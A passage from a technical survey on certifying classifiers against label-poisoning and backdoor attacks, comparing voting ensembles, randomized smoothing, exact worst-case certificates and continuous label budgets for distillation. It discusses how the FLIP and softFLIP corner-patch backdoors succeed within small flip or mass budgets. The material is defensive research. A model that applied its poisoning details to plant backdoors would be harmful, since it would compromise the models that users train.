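With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each trained on 50 labels, clean accuracy was 89.0% and certified accuracy was 50% at 392 label flips. With 50 models, clean accuracy was 90.9%, but certified accuracy was down to 50% at only 25 flips. More models allow larger vote gaps, but each model learns from fewer labels. This lowers clean accuracy only slightly here because the models share features and have little left to learn from the labels. When Levine and Feizi also allowed for altered images, the models couldn't share features,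 and clean accuracy was 70.2% with 50 models and 44.5% with 1,000.

FLIP's corner-patch attack needed only 300 label flips, which is within the certified 392. Its headline attack used 1,000, and a vote among 1,000 models can never certify more than 500. The 392 comes from ordinary test images, and votes on images with the trigger may be closer, which would lower the number of flips certified.

This count assumes that a single flip can change any model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many flips each model can withstand. For one type of network on CIFAR-10, the median certificate among correctly classified images was 219 flips with 10 models and 173 with 1,000. A single network, with no voting, still had some certified predictions at up to 1,000 flips. All of these networks were infinitely wide and sat on top of fixed features, so the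 results don't cover the ResNets that FLIP attacked.

### Random relabelling and exact worst cases

Another approach adds random label noise on purpose. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, consider what would happen if the user flipped each label with probability q, trained a model, and repeated this for every possible outcome of the flips. The final prediction is the majority answer. If the majority is large, a few deliberate flips can't overturn it, because they barely change the distribution of noisy datasets. In a two-class problem where a share p of the outcomes gives the majority answer, the prediction is safe against r flips if

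r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q / (1 − q)))

With q = 0.12 and p = 0.99, this certifies only one flip. To certify 175, the share that disagrees would have to be below 10⁻²³⁰, which is too small to confirm by repeated training. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear classifier on fixed features and bound the probability with a formula. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the training labels.

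On CIFAR-10, a multi-class version had 50% certified accuracy at 175 label flips, less than half the number later reached with voting. On a set of dog and fish pictures with 1,800 training images, certified accuracy was 81.3% at 23 flips. The same number of flips could change more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions. The loss in clean accuracy varies. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the certified classifier scored 94.5% and an undefended network 99.1%.

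Voting and smoothing give only a lower limit on what a model can withstand. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) calculate the true worst case for infinitely wide networks. With a suitable loss, training such a network is equivalent to training a support vector machine classifier with the network's kernel. The attacker's nested problem, choosing labels that do the most harm once the model is trained on them, then becomes a single optimisation problem. Existing software can solve it exactly, although the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

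The tested networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as research papers linked by citations. On a two-class version of the Cora-ML dataset, the best network had a certified accuracy of 79.1% when the attacker could flip 5% of the training labels, compared with 22.7% for a network that ignored the links. But the training set had only 20 labels, so 5% means one flip. When the attacker could flip four labels, no predictions were certified.

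That calculation lets the attacker choose a different set of flips for each test input, but a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Under this restriction, the graph networks that Sabanayagam and colleagues compared at four flips each kept more than 40% of their predictions. A backdoor attacker faces the same restriction, since one set of labels has to work on many triggered images.

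*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) puts the practical limit of the exact method at 20 to 40 labels in total, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues put it at a few hundred. Both limits are far too low for most distillation. The 2026 paper reports that its method, which scales much further, outperforms the exact method on Cora-ML when 10% of labels are wrong. This can happen because an exact certificate describes only one model, and a different model may be harder to attack.

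### When every label changes slightly

All of these budgets count altered examples. Voting covers soft edits, because each model has only one vote however its labels change. But moving 0.01 of a vector's probability counts as one altered example, just as flipping a label does. A supplier who makes that edit to all 50,000 CIFAR-10 vectors has altered labels in every part of the dataset. That is a hundred times the most altered examples that 1,000 voting models could ever certify, so the user has no guarantee even if the edits are harmless.

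Replacing each soft label with its top class lets a user count some of these attacks as label flips again, because only edits that change the top class still matter. The user could then train an ensemble of voting models on the hardened labels. The guarantee would cover any number and kind of soft-label edits, as long as few enough of them changed a top class. The user would lose the small probabilities, and would have a large ensemble instead of one small student.

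To keep the probabilities, the user needs a budget that limits the size of each edit and not the number of edits. Such a budget is easy to derive for kernel regression, where a class's score is a sum of label entries weighted by the influences aᵢ. If no entry changes by more than m, the score changes by at most

m · Σᵢ |aᵢ|

When the unaltered labels are hard, m limits the mass moved per example. The margin is the rise in the target score needed to change the prediction, allowing for any fall in the true class's score. The prediction is safe if m is less than the margin divided by Σ|aᵢ|.

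The ten training examples from the earlier illustration have influences of 0.20, 0.16, 0.12, 0.10, 0.10, 0.08, 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04, which sum to 1. Suppose the margin is 0.30.

| Largest change to one label | Labels the attacker may edit | Largest rise in target score | Prediction safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a flip) | 1 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 1 (a flip) | 2 | 0.36 | No |
| 0.49 | 4 | 0.28 | Yes |
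| 0.49 | 5 | 0.33 | No |
| 0.29 | 10 | 0.29 | Yes |

A certificate that counts flips covers a change to only one label. A limit on how much probability mass moves allows changes to all ten labels, as long as each change is below 0.30. A single flip is safe under the first budget but exceeds the 0.30 limit, so neither budget includes every change the other allows.

### Certificates for continuous changes

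Work on regression, where labels are numbers, has already produced this kind of guarantee. In *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) let up to k labels change, each within a chosen interval. Least-squares predictions are weighted sums of the labels, so the worst case is easy to compute by multiplying each label's weight by its largest allowed change and adding up the k largest results. Setting k to the size of the dataset lets every label change within its interval.

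They applied this to a model that predicts salaries from census data. The table shows the percentage of test predictions that the attacker can't move by more than $2,000.

| Largest change to one salary | 1% of labels | 2% of labels | 5% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.1 |
| $2,000 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 84.1 | 35.2 |
| $4,000 | 91.2 | 84.2 | 14.2 | 0 |
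| $10,000 | 69.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

Changing 10% of the labels by $1,000, 5% by $2,000 or 1% by $10,000 produces the same total change, but the guaranteed shares are 97.1%, 84.1% and 69.6% respectively. Concentrated changes are therefore the most dangerous, as they were in the ten-example attack.

The table also shows how large the influences are in practice. At a limit of $2,000 on 10% of labels, a prediction is safe only if the absolute influences of its most influential tenth of labels sum to no more than 1. That sum exceeds 1 for 64.8% of the predictions. Influences can be negative, so Σ|aᵢ| can be well above 1 even when the influences sum to 1, and a larger Σ|aᵢ| lowers the safe limit on each label. Stronger regularisation makes more predictions certifiable but lowers accuracy, by as much as two percentage points in one set of comparisons by Meyer and colleagues.

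*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2022) handles numerical labels by taking the median prediction of many models instead of a majority vote. This guarantees the accuracy of up to 50% of predictions when 1% of the training set is corrupt, and up to 30% when 4% is corrupt. Although the labels are numerical, the budget still counts altered examples rather than measuring the size of the changes, so the guarantee has the same problem with small changes to every example.

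*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) applies continuous label budgets to ordinary neural networks. The budget limits how many labels in each batch may change, up to the whole batch, and by how much. The method tracks the lowest and highest values each weight could have reached. At every training step, it calculates the range of gradients that any allowed label change could produce and widens each weight's range to match. A prediction is certified if every set of weights within the final ranges gives it.

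The range of possible values for each weight can only grow during training. Suppose the possible label changes make one weight's gradient uncertain by 0.02 at each step, and the step size is 0.1. The weight's range then widens by at least 0.002 per step. After 10,000 steps it is at least 20 wide, which is too wide to be useful for most networks. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds are also particularly loose for cross-entropy with more than two classes, the loss that most students train on.

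Their best results avoid these difficulties. In one, they froze a network's early layers and fine-tuned only the last layer to tell normal from abnormal eye scans, with 6,000 scans per batch. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. They also certified a household electricity model and the last layers of a network that predicts steering angles, both regression tasks. For label flips in MNIST, voting gave better guarantees at every budget, although it used 3,000 models.

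*MIBP-Cert* (2024) allows budgets that constrain many examples jointly. A user could in principle limit the total probability mass moved across those examples, or require the probabilities for each class to add up to a known total. The method is best suited to tabular data, so it is not yet a solution for image classifiers.

### Who enforces the limit?

A dishonest supplier won't respect a limit on moved mass, so the user has to impose one. One way is to mix the supplied vectors, with weight w, with the true labels, which keeps every entry within w of its true value. If the user first trains a kernel regression model on the true labels alone, any prediction it makes with a margin above w · Σ|aᵢ| is safe from whatever vectors the supplier sends. With w = 0.1 and influences like those in the ten-example illustration, a margin just above 0.10 is enough.

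When an input has this guarantee, no supplied vectors can change its predicted class, including honest ones. The teacher can therefore correct the student's mistakes only on inputs without the guarantee. The same tradeoff applies if the user starts from a trusted teacher's vectors and limits how far a better but less trusted teacher can move them. A larger limit gives the second teacher more room both to help and to do harm.

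For real networks, a guarantee may be impossible even at w = 0.1. If softFLIP mixes probabilities, its corner-patch attack succeeded every time without changing any label entry by more than 0.1. No valid certificate for changes of that size could then have covered the triggered trucks, however it was computed.
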